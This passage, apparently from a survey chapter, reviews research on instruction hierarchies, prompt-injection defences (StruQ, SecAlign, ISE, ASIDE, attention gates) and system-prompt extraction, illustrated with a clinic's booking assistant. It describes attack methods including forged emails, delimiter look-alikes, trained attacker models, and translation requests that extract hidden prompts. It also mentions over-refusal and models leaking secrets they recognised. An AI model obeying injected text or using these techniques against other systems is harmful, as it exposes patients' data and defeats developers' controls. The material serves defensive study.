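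A higher role can still give a tool authority. McCauley and colleagues mention a system that requires its assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker. The checker's decision arrives as a tool result, but the assistant must follow it because the system's instruction says so. That instruction doesn't cover an email that claims to contain the same decision. The clinic can therefore tell its assistant to accept the booking tool's answer about whether a slot is free, while giving no weight to an email about the slot.

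### The rule applied to the clinic's staff rule

Guo and colleagues also state the hierarchy formally. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting down from the highest. At each step,

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one reply belongs to both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A lower role's constraints apply only if some reply that the higher roles permit also satisfies them. Suppose the clinic has left its staff rule in the prompt, and a patient asks about it in a conversation that also includes the insurer's email.

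| Instruction, from highest role to lowest | Does any permitted reply satisfy it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: tell patients nothing about the reserved slots | Yes | Replies that reveal them drop out |
| User: answer in Spanish | Yes | Only Spanish replies remain |
| User: state how many slots the clinic holds back | No | The model ignores this request |
| Tool (the insurer's email): include Ana's diagnosis | Yes, unless a higher role forbids it | The request takes effect |

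After the third step, the model can give any reply in Spanish that doesn't mention the reserved slots, such as a list of free times or a suggestion to call reception.

The table treats the patient's two requests separately. The formula, read literally, gives each role a single set of instructions, so if a patient made both requests in one message, the model would ignore the request for Spanish along with the conflicting one. Guo and colleagues' explanation of the formula is more sensible, since it has the model ignore only the conflicting instructions.

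The last row is more worrying. If nobody has told the model to keep diagnoses out of replies to insurers, a request for a diagnosis conflicts with no instruction, so under the formula the model complies. The hierarchy needs a further rule that tool results have no authority of their own. McCauley and colleagues build that assumption into their benchmark, and Kariyappa and Suh count any action beyond what the higher roles authorised as a conflict. The clinic would be wise to write the rule into its prompt.

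### Training against an attacker that adapts

Training a model to follow the hierarchy is difficult. The model may fail a test because the task was hard, not because it ranked the instructions wrongly. Many conflicts are matters of degree, and if a second model judges them, the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A model can also score well on secrecy by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, designed a set of training tasks called IH-Challenge to avoid these problems.

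Each task has a high-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades the reply. The instructions are easy to follow when nothing opposes them, such as including a certain word, writing valid JSON (a data format), or never revealing a PIN. Harder tasks combine two to six of these, or ask the model to find a detail in a message and output it in a fixed form. The grader checks only the high-ranked instruction, so it works whatever text fills the slot. A language model wrote the tasks and their graders. The researchers kept a task only if its grader correctly separated good sample replies from bad ones, and then reviewed the tasks by hand.

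During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the slot:

1. It proposes a message that might make the defender, the model in training, break the high-ranked instruction.
2. It tries the message on the current version of the defender and receives the grader's verdict.
3. It revises the message, and repeats these steps until it stops or runs out of tries.
4. The defender writes several replies to the final message, and reinforcement learning makes the replies that passed more likely in future.

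The attacker's own weights never change, but its attacks become harder because it tests them on an improving defender.

In some of the tasks, the model fails if it refuses needlessly. In one, the high-ranked message gives a password and states that it isn't confidential, and the attacker rewords a harmless request so that it looks forbidden. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A clinic's model trained without these tasks might refuse to tell Ana the time of her own appointment.

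### What the training achieved

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, this way. The first six rows below show how often the model followed the higher-ranked instruction or resisted the attack.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Attacks by people who could keep revising them | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
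| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| A fixed set of injections against agents | 44% | 100% |
| Share of chat replies preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The attacks by people are the most convincing of these tests. The 127 participants could refine each attack as often as they liked, and those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original, but succeeded much less often. Having the trained model also check its own replies raised resistance to about 93%.

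A perfect score on a fixed set of injections is weaker evidence, since a real attacker can write new ones. Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout training. So a determined attacker can still make progress, though the self-check slowed this one considerably.

The model didn't improve on conflicts between system and developer instructions, which matters mainly to the provider, whose rules an application's developer might contradict. The clinic's staff rule is a developer instruction that a user might contradict, and the model improved by 12 points on conflicts of that kind. Scores on science and mathematics questions didn't fall. Chat preference fell slightly, and a separate measure of whether users like the style of the replies fell from 46% to 40%. A clinic would probably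 accept those losses for better adherence to its rules, but a company selling a general chat assistant might hesitate.

### Conflicts that arrive through tools

Ranking works less well when the conflict comes from a tool. Across the 2,323 conflict scenarios in IH-Benchmark, McCauley and colleagues found that models upheld the system's instructions against the user's in 84.6% of cases on average, and the user's task against a tool's text in 69.6%. The best configuration, GPT 5.4 with medium reasoning effort, scored 98.3% and 97.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in a tool result and upheld the system's instructions against users in 93.1% of cases. Other models were much weaker against tools than against users, such as Grok 4.20, which scored 61.2% against tools and 92.7% against users. A clinic that tested Grok only with patients trying to override its instructions would overestimate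 how well it resists instructions in email.

The models' resistance varied with the injected instruction. In the simulated support desk, they refused to close other people's tickets in 94.0% of cases and to reveal another ticket's details in 86.8%, but they resisted instructions to misreport a tool's output in only 45.4%. On these figures, a forged email would be more likely to make the assistant tell Ana something false about her appointment than to make it interfere with someone else's records. McCauley and colleagues can't rule out that part of the difference comes from providers training their models against the more obviously harmful actions.

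When the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, average compliance in direct conflicts with users rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A detailed warning about injected text in tool results raised average resistance to it from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%. The clinic would therefore have to test any such warning on the model it uses.

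### Position can outweigh role

A system message comes first, has a higher-ranked role than later messages, and reads like a policy. To separate the effects of these differences, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the text of each instruction the same and changed its position, its role and the label that named its source. They gave 14 open-weight models incompatible instructions, such as two naming styles for the same field, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies with code. The percentages below count only replies that followed one of the instructions.

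When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of replies, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When the same lines came in separate messages, models followed the first in only 23% to 63% of replies. Every Qwen model followed an instruction from the operator (the party running the application) in fewer than half of its conflicts with later lines, even though the instruction was in the system message. The rate was 6% to 17% in Qwen 3 and 12% to 42% in Qwen 3.5. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy, followed the operator's instruction in 63% and 76% of conflicts.

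The researchers also found that the system role could be a disadvantage. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's instruction less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a user message with a label naming the operator. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. It may have more to do with tools than with roles, because the chat templates also place the tool definitions in the system message, so moving the instruction changed its position relative to them. The effect disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no tools.

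Laddha and colleagues used short, artificial instructions and tested no hosted commercial models, so their percentages may not apply to the clinic's assistant. The clinic could still test its rules in different positions in the prompt, especially if it runs an open model. Putting the operator's instruction last increased the share of conflicts in which the model followed it by 20 to 48 percentage points in Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 in gpt-oss. But a model that gives priority to the latest text will also give priority to an injection in the latest email. The clinic would be unlikely to spot the problem from the assistant's replies, since at most 2.9% of replies in the study mentioned or hinted at a conflict.

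### Right reasoning, wrong reply

A model has to find the relevant instructions, decide which one takes priority, and write a reply that follows it. Kariyappa and Suh read the written reasoning of three models to find which of these steps failed. They also inserted harmless exchanges between the system's instruction and the user's conflicting request, which generally made failures more common.

In a small demonstration, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and the user's last message asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases when there was one harmless exchange in between, and in none when there were eight. But when the researchers asked it whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it answered correctly almost every time, even in long conversations where it failed to follow them.

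In tests of secrecy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to identify the right rule but fail to follow it in its reply. In one example, the system prompt contained an access code that the model had to keep out of its replies, and the user asked for the instructions as pseudocode. The model wrote in its reasoning that the code must not appear, then included it in the pseudocode. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, but here it at least shows that the model had found the right rule.

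Kariyappa and Suh caught many such errors by having each model review its draft replies and rewrite any that broke a higher-ranked instruction. This cut violations of ordinary rules, such as those on format, by 81% to 99%, but raised the median response time by 48%. Checking the input while the model drafted its reply added only 17%, but this check can't catch mistakes in the reply. Against attackers who revised their messages, the input check reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%, and the draft review reduced them by 30%.

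Secrets were harder to protect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often approved its own refusals even when they quoted the protected phrase. Ordinary code can find a fixed phrase in a draft more reliably than a model can, but it won't find a paraphrase of the clinic's staff rule.

### Judging a source by its style

Ye and colleagues attribute these failures to what they call role confusion. They argue that a model identifies the speaker largely from how the text sounds, so an attacker can gain a role's authority by imitating its style.

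To test this, they took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in the tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations. Across four models, the probes assigned text written like a user's message but placed inside tool tags a 76% to 88% probability of being a user's, and at most 20% of being a tool's. In one conversation, the model's own reasoning scored about 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% inside user tags.

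The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a file to an outsider, the command stayed the same and the surrounding text varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes scored the command as least like a user's message, and 70% of the time when they scored it as most like one. Simply claiming that the command came from the user often raised the score. In a separate experiment with forged reasoning, rewriting the forgery in a neutral style while preserving its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

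Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks, but that may be too strong for the best models. A model trained by Guo and colleagues also resisted kinds of attack absent from its training, and the probes have been used on only four open models. Two of those four, however, were the gpt-oss models, whose training in the hierarchy helped them uphold the operator's instruction in the study by Laddha and colleagues. Even these models represented a user-style command in a tool result as mostly a user's. Training a model to obey the ranking evidently doesn't guarantee that it can tell which role a text belongs to, so some researchers try to build the distinction into the model's internal representation of each token.

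### Disclosure without a conflict

A ranking settles conflicts between instructions but does not restrict what the model reads or what its replies reveal. Even a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly would answer Ana's brother if he used her phone.

Obeying a secrecy rule also doesn't guarantee noninterference, because the formal rule applies to each reply separately and ignores how often the model gives it. Suppose the clinic forbids any mention of the reserved slots. "Please ring reception" and "I can offer the times listed" both obey this rule. But if the model usually gives the first reply when the clinic holds back two slots and the second when it holds back three, a patient who asks often enough can tell the two cases apart. IH-Challenge's graders would pass all of those replies, because each grader checks one reply against one set of instructions.

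## Representing instructions and data differently inside the model

Ye and colleagues found that a model identifies the speaker largely from the style of the text, even when correct role tags surround it. Some researchers have therefore looked for marks that a sender can't imitate and a model can't easily overlook. They have tried putting reserved tokens around the data, training on examples that contain injections, and changing the numbers that represent each token or how information passes between tokens.

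### Why a tag is a weak signal

A model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that it looks up in a table. The table has one row per token, so "cancel" has the same embedding in Ana's message as in a stranger's email. The model also takes in each token's position, but position doesn't show who wrote the token. Information about the source has to come from the tags at the edges of the message. It reaches "cancel" through attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it.

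In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that only a few tokens carry this information, so its influence is likely to fade over a long text.

Vocabulary doesn't separate the two kinds of text either. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the tokenizer, 61.5% to 82.3% of the different tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages. They express the problem as a minimum error. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible judge of a token's source is wrong at a rate of

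½(1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. A judge that sees only ordinary embeddings must therefore make mistakes, because the sets share words such as "cancel". A mark on every token can remove that overlap.

### Reserved delimiters

*StruQ* (2024) introduced structured queries, in which the application sends its instructions and its data to the model as separate parts. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which attacks this design, describes how it works:

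1. The developer reserves special tokens that mark where data starts and stops.
2. A filter deletes any copies of those tokens from incoming text.
3. The developer fine-tunes a base model, one that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, on clean examples and on examples with an injected instruction in the data. In the second kind, the correct reply ignores the injection.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues on Llama-2-13B suggests that most of the resistance to injection comes from the training examples rather than the reserved tokens. Trained only on clean examples, the model resisted 50.6% of injections when it used reserved tokens and 50.8% when it used plain-text markers. Trained on injected examples as well, it resisted 99.2% and 92.3%, respectively. Those figures fell to 82.9% and 80.5% when the researchers placed injections at both the beginning and the end of the data instead of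 only at the end, so the model had apparently learned something about where injections usually occur.

The filter also has a gap because it deletes only exact copies of the delimiters. *SecOPD* (2026) describes attacks that replace the official delimiters with tokens that have similar embeddings. *May I have your Attention?* reports that known hand-written attacks on StruQ models succeed close to 0% of the time, but attacks generated by an optimisation program succeed about 60% of the time.

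### Preference training

StruQ's training uses only correct replies. SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign also discourage replies that follow the injection, as *LocalAlign* (2026) explains. Each of their training examples contains a user's instruction, an injection in the data and two replies, one following the user and the other following the injection. The training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second.

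This works well against fixed attacks. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a released Meta-SecAlign version of Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for tasks such as paying bills. Injections succeeded in 2.1% of cases, compared with 23.1% for the original model. When there was no attack, the Meta-SecAlign version completed 67.0% of tasks, compared with 53.7% for the original. *CounterSteer* (2026) reports that SecAlign stopped a class of attack that got past every tested defence that needs no retraining.

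The training also made the SecAlign model prone to answering earlier text instead of the current question. On school mathematics questions, it scored 92.2% when it saw only the question, but 2.0% when a worked example came first. The original model scored 93.7% with the example. In tests with worked examples, the SecAlign model often answered an example instead of the question. In one conversation, after a question about Thai food, the user asked how to prepare a given food and supplied "chocolate chip cookies" as data, but the model wrote a recipe for Pad Thai. It returned to the recipe when the user's next message was about something else.

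Shilov and colleagues suspect that the training data was too narrow because it contained only single exchanges, and they expect more varied data to help. The clinic would need to check this before using such a model, since patients often change their minds in a second message.

Attackers who adapt to the defense succeed much more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that an automated search for effective injections had a 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign in a simulated agent.

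### A vector added to every token

Wu and colleagues put the mark on the tokens themselves. Their method, Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), has a second table with one learned vector for each of four sources: system, user, data and the model's own output. The embedding of the *m*-th token becomes

*e*ₘ = *E*ᵀᵒᵏ[*x*ₘ] + *E*ˢᵉᵍ[*h*ₘ],

where *x*ₘ is the token and *h*ₘ is its source. Every word of the insurer's email then carries the data vector, however long the email is. The application assigns the source, so nothing the sender types can change it. The model learns the four vectors during ordinary fine-tuning, which also updates all its other weights.

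With clean training examples, ISE raised average resistance to injections from 50.6% to 66.4%. With injected examples, it raised resistance to the attacks at both ends of the data from 82.9% to 90.3%. It also raised average resistance to 15 requests for the system prompt by at least 10 percentage points. Part of that gain is misleading because the most resistant model followed instructions poorly. When it complied with a request, it sometimes output only part of the prompt, which the scoring didn't count as a leak.

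Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE gives limited protection against adaptive attacks. They tested it only on single exchanges, using models with 8 or 13 billion parameters. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends ISE with a second learned vector for each source.

### A rotated embedding for data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding a vector to them. If *E*[*x*] is the ordinary embedding of token *x*, their model uses

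*e*(*x*) = *E*[*x*] if *x* belongs to an instruction, and *e*(*x*) = *R* *E*[*x*] if *x* belongs to data.

The matrix *R* divides the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), and the dot product of the two is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The dot product is 0 for every pair, so a token's data embedding is always at right angles to its instruction embedding. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters to learn.

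A developer can convert an existing model by changing its code to accept a label for each token and rotate the tokens labelled as data, then fine-tuning the model so that it learns what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues trained six pretrained models on 51,800 examples, each with an instruction, an input and a reply, and none containing an attack.

The test for separation places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B) compared with the same models trained with reserved tokens and an explanatory prompt. For Qwen3 8B, the score rose from 45.3% to 71.4%. ISE did not consistently improve scores in this comparison, and it lowered Qwen3 8B's score to 34.7%.

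The table gives average attack success rates across the six models, which also included Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the first four tests, the attack comes in a document or other input, and in the last two, the user attacks the system's instructions.

| Test | Reserved tokens and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Injections in emails, web pages and tables | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| Injections in code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
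| StruQ's attacks, at the end of the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ's attacks, at both ends of the data | 45% | 36% |
| Obtaining a password from the system prompt | 56% | 47% |
| Making the model break a simple rule | 72% | 72% |

Some of these averages combine very different results. For attacks at both ends of the data, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B improved greatly, while the other four models changed by less than five points in either direction. On AlpacaEval, a general test of helpfulness, every model scored within three points of its counterpart. But Mistral 7B's score on the separation benchmark's own measure of usefulness fell from 45.0% to 25.3%.

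Zverev and colleagues also checked that the rotation caused the improvement. When they gave the injected words ordinary embeddings and left everything else unchanged, the model followed nearly twice as many injections.

Even so, marking data tokens perfectly doesn't guarantee that the model will treat them as data. In the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could separate instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer, yet 41.3% of StruQ's attacks at the end of the data succeeded. Pant and colleagues suggest that ASIDE provides the separation their proof calls for. That seems too generous, because the rotation only marks which tokens are data, and the model still has to learn from examples how to treat them.

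### Larger models and attackers that learn

ASIDE did badly on agent tasks when Shilov and colleagues applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model larger than any in the original study. They tried several ways of training the model, and the version they chose completed 9 of AgentDojo's 95 tasks with no attack, compared with 60 for the unmodified model. In 79 tasks, it got no result from any tool. For example, when asked to work through a to-do list on a web page, it wrote that it was fetching the list but did not fetch it.

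Three of ASIDE's inventors took part in this study, which makes a careless implementation less likely. On a set of multiple-choice questions that followed worked examples, the ASIDE version also scored 52.1%, compared with 68.3% for the unmodified model. The researchers suspect that broad retraining on narrow data caused losses of this second kind. Their own design, Heads of Security, leaves all of the model's weights alone and changes only its attention. A model has many attention heads, each of which distributes its attention over earlier tokens in its own way. The design gives each head a set of gates, so that its weight on token *j* becomes proportional to

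*g*ⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ),

where *s*ⱼ is the head's usual score for the token and *g*ⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the gate for the token's source. Suppose a head pays equal attention to the clinic's instruction and to an injected one. If the gate is 0.9 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the head now gives 90% of its attention to the clinic's instruction and 10% to the other. Other heads can learn to keep reading the email, so that the model can still summarise it. For Llama-3.3-70B, training adjusts only 46,080 numbers, compared with 349 million for SecAlign.

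Shilov and colleagues tested the defences by using reinforcement learning to train attackers that rewrote injections. The table shows the success rate of the best attacker they report against each model, on 100 new cases.

| Model and attack | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained attackers | 97% | 85% | 10% |
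| Llama-3.3-70B, fixed attacks | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained attackers | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Testing GPT-OSS-20B with only the fixed attacks would have suggested that it needed no defence. The figures for Heads of Security are impressive, but they probably understate the risk, because an attacker that trains against this defence rarely succeeds and so has few successes to learn from. The best attacker against it had trained against SecAlign instead.

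Another attack, which had full access to the weights, reached a 50% success rate against Heads of Security on GPT-OSS-20B, using about three times as much computation as it needed against the other two versions. The extra computation may not deter a serious attacker, and anyone can download an open model's weights.

The gates have drawbacks too. On AgentDyn, another benchmark for agents, Llama-3.3-70B completed 18.3% of tasks with them and 33.7% without. GPT-OSS-20B also warned about only 3.1% of injections while summarising emails, down from 11.0%.

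### What each design needs

| Design | Mark | What training changes | What the application supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Reserved tokens around the data | The model's weights | Separate data and a filter |
| SecAlign | A separate input section for the data | An added set of weights (349 million for a 70-billion-parameter model) | Separate data |
| ISE | A learned vector on every token | All weights and one vector per source | A source for every token |
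| ASIDE | A rotation of every data token | All weights | A label for every token |
| Heads of Security | Gates on attention, by source | Only the gates | A trust level for every token |

All five require access to the weights and some training. The last three also require changes to the code that runs the model. A clinic that rents a commercial model can't make these changes and depends on what the provider has done. For a clinic that runs an open model, SecAlign is probably the easiest to adopt, because developers can download a trained version. The clinic would still need to test it in long conversations.

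Training and architecture work together. A model has to learn through training what a rotation or an added vector means, and StruQ's training relies on delimiters. Marks on individual tokens have an advantage over delimiters because the application adds them outside the text, where a sender can't forge them.

The application can label text correctly only if it knows which text is data. This is easy for the clinic's mailbox, where everything comes from outside. It is harder when Ana pastes an email into the chat, because the application receives one message from a patient and would normally label all of it as hers.

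### When a document contains steps to follow

Some text is both data and instructions. Suppose Ana uploads a letter in which her neurologist tells her to book a blood test and then a scan a week later, and she asks the assistant to book both. If the application labels the letter as data, a model that strictly separates data from instructions may describe the appointments without booking them. Labeling the letter as an instruction would let anyone who can alter it direct the assistant.

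Shilov and colleagues say that strict separation suits only content that the model should treat purely as data. It doesn't suit installing software, to use their example, because the agent has to follow somebody else's instructions. An instruction hierarchy is more flexible, since it can let the model follow steps in a document when they serve the user's request. But the model then has to judge which steps serve the request, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

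The clinic could avoid the choice by keeping the letter labelled as data and having the model list the steps in it. Ana would tick the ones she wants, and the application would send those to the model as her instructions. This takes her a moment and lets her leave out an added step if she recognises it as wrong, though she might not notice a changed date.

### Why the reply can still disclose data

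All of these designs try to keep the insurer's email from directing the assistant, but none of them makes Ana's diagnosis harder to read. Pant and colleagues write the output of attention as a sum of two parts,

Σ_{*j* in *T*} *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σ_{*j* in *U*} *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ,

where *T* and *U* are the trusted and untrusted tokens, *α*ⱼ is the weight on token *j*, and *v*ⱼ is the information it contributes. If the application labels Ana's record as data, the time of her visit can reach the reply only through the second part. Her diagnosis can reach it in the same way.

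The marks don't obscure the data either. Let *u* and *v* be the embeddings of "epilepsy" and "asthma". ISE adds the same vector to both, so their difference is still *u* − *v*. ASIDE applies the same rotation *R* to both, which preserves the distance between them, so |*Ru* − *Rv*| = |*u* − *v*|. The model can distinguish the two diagnoses as easily as before, so its replies can still depend on which one the record contains.

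Secrets in the instructions are also vulnerable. In the password test, the system prompt included an instruction to keep the password secret, and the attacker's message was labelled as data. The ASIDE models revealed the password in 36.4% to 55.2% of attempts, compared with 44.3% to 65.5% for the models without ASIDE.

Resisting injections prevents the disclosures that depend on them, such as a reply to a forged email that asks for Ana's diagnosis. It does not prevent disclosure to Ana's brother when he is using her phone, because he can ask for the diagnosis directly.

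Making the model attend less to all untrusted text isn't a practical solution. Shilov and colleagues reduced every head's attention to untrusted text by the same amount. At the strongest setting, which cut that text's weight relative to trusted text to about 4% of normal, GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.6% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 59.6% when each head had its own gates. The model still attended to the untrusted text slightly, so a diagnosis in that text could still have affected the reply.

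## Trying to keep a system prompt secret

Marking the user's text as data did little to protect a password in the system prompt, and training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's reduces disclosure but doesn't eliminate it. Developers who want to hide their instructions have therefore tried defences designed specifically for secrecy, from extra warnings to prompts that contain no readable text.

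### What developers hope to hide

A competitor who obtains a product's system prompt can run the same instructions on the same model and sell a copy. The prompt may also contain rules that work less well once people know them, such as the clinic's rule about reserved slots or instructions on when to refuse. Some developers put credentials in the prompt, although a tool can hold those instead.

Leaked instructions can also help with further attacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent. Attackers could use details from its leaked prompt to abuse one of its tools and extract configuration files. The tool was poorly protected, so keeping the prompt secret would only have delayed an attacker who guessed what the tool could do.

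The opposing view is that developers should write a system prompt as if everyone will read it. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues quote OWASP's guidance that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. They advise developers to leave out anything they would not want exposed, however firmly the prompt orders the model to protect it. Strangers have already extracted the prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products and posted them on GitHub.

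Much of this disagreement is about the task instructions that remain in a prompt after developers move credentials, customer records and access rules into ordinary code. The model needs those instructions, and they are what a competitor would copy. The argument for writing prompts that could safely be published is therefore strong on security grounds but weaker on commercial ones. A clinic loses little if a rival reads how its assistant books appointments, but a company whose whole product is a carefully written prompt loses more, so it has a reason to pay to keep the prompt secret if that can be done.

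### Leakage in 1,200 applications

Yang and colleagues tested how well 1,200 applications kept their prompts secret, choosing 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They collected extraction requests from public sources and sent each one to every application ten times. Overall, 1,064 applications leaked their prompts, and the share on each platform ranged from 81.0% to 93.5%.

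The researchers did not have the actual prompts to compare the replies with. Where a developer had left contact details, they asked the developer to confirm the leak. Otherwise, they required the same content to appear in at least seven of the ten replies to a request, and two researchers then reviewed the logs separately and had to agree.

Repetition is imperfect evidence that a leaked prompt is real, because a model that invents a plausible prompt may invent much the same one each time, so the true rate could be somewhat lower. But some leaks were undoubtedly real, such as a travel-planning application's prompt that contained a working key for a map service. The developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers.

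About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction against disclosure in their prompts. Such instructions therefore often fail, but their success rate is unknown, because the researchers could read only the prompts that leaked and could not tell how many of the other 136 applications had one.

The leaked prompts varied in how sensitive they were:

| Content | Share of leaking applications |
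|---|---|
| Task instructions and operating rules | 100% |
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% |
| Documents from the application's knowledge base | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% |
| Credentials, private service addresses and system identifiers | 1.6% |
| Internal rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

About 85% of the leaks exposed only instructions and rules, even if no application belonged to two of the smaller categories. About 17 applications leaked credentials. Their developers had an urgent problem that was simple to fix, while most of the others risked, at worst, having their product copied.

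Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. In its bounty policy, which the researchers quote, OpenAI says that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that someone can fix directly. That description is fair, since no particular line of code causes a model to recite its prompt.

### What a planted code can show

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues wrote the system prompt for their test, NEVAN, themselves, so they could verify whether a model had revealed it. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model output the planted 16-character code exactly. Of the 363 models, 17 could not be tested, some because they handled only audio. The AI agent and its human operator got the code from 296 of the remaining 346, or 86%.

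Simple requests were often enough. Asking for a French translation of the instructions produced the code from 116 models, and asking for a rewrite in simpler English produced it from 67 more. Including four models released later, 170 of 300 successes involved a language other than English. Most of those involved French, but the researchers tried French first and stopped testing each model after one success, so the count doesn't show that French works better than other languages.

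Fifty models did not reveal the code, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Older models from the same companies, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, had revealed it. Late in the campaign, the researchers tried many other approaches in about 2,700 conversations and obtained only one more code. The newest models are evidently harder to persuade, at least by these methods.

A success shows that the model disclosed the code in one conversation, but not how often it would do so, because a model that fails once in a thousand attempts counts the same as one that fails every time. Still, a single disclosure is enough to compromise a password.

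Failing to get the code is weaker evidence, since another method might work. The scoring also ignored paraphrases, so a model could have explained all its other instructions and still been counted as resisting.

### Warnings and decoys

Yang and colleagues built LeakBench to compare defences, using 50 prompts like those in real applications. They assembled 200 extraction requests for each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also wrote about 5,000 ordinary requests to test whether a protected application still did its job. GPT-4.1 scored leakage and usefulness from 1 to 10.

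The cheapest defences add text to the prompt. Besides a plain warning, the researchers tested four:

- rare or irrelevant words scattered around the real instructions
- a long, meaningless passage before them
- a conspicuous false prompt for attackers to find
- a limit on how much text the model may refer to at once

These four defences kept usefulness fairly high, at 6.0 to 7.6, but leakage scores remained between 5.3 and 7.1. None did better than a plain warning on all three models. A decoy may satisfy an attacker who stops at the first answer, but a model that repeats its whole context will repeat the real prompt as well.

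The sandwich defence, another common method, puts warnings both before and after the user's message. Nayan and colleagues tested it against PLeak, an automated search for requests that make a model reveal its prompt. The score for exact recovery of the prompt, where 1 means complete success, fell from 0.92 to 0.52 on LLaMA 3.2, but only from 0.95 to 0.90 on Qwen2.5.

### Attention drift

Why does a model ignore a warning that it has just read? Yang and colleagues propose that its attention moves from the warning to the attacker's request, which they call attention drift. They measured the model's attention to each with the ratio

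*A*ᵈᵉᶠ / (*A*ᵈᵉᶠ + *A*ᵃᵈᵛ),

where *A*ᵈᵉᶠ is the average attention that the reply's tokens give to the warning's tokens, and *A*ᵃᵈᵛ is the average that they give to the request's. A ratio of 0.5 means equal attention. The researchers combined 10 system prompts, 100 warnings and 200 attacks, which gave 200,000 cases per model. The ratio tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, even at the first word of the reply.

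They then looked for where in the computation the difference arises. The softmax function uses exponentials to convert each token's score into an attention weight, so a token with a clearly negative score gets almost no weight. Most tokens in both groups had negative scores, but the attacker's request had slightly more non-negative ones, and those were slightly higher on average.

The researchers derive an approximate formula for how much more attention the request gets than the warning:

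*e*^(*μ*ᵃ − *μ*ᵈ) × (*n*ᵃ*ρ*ᵃ) / (*n*ᵈ*ρ*ᵈ).

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *ρ* is the share with non-negative scores, and *μ* is the average of those scores. "a" stands for the attacker's request and "d" for the defensive warning. The paper concludes that softmax turns a small advantage into a dominant one.

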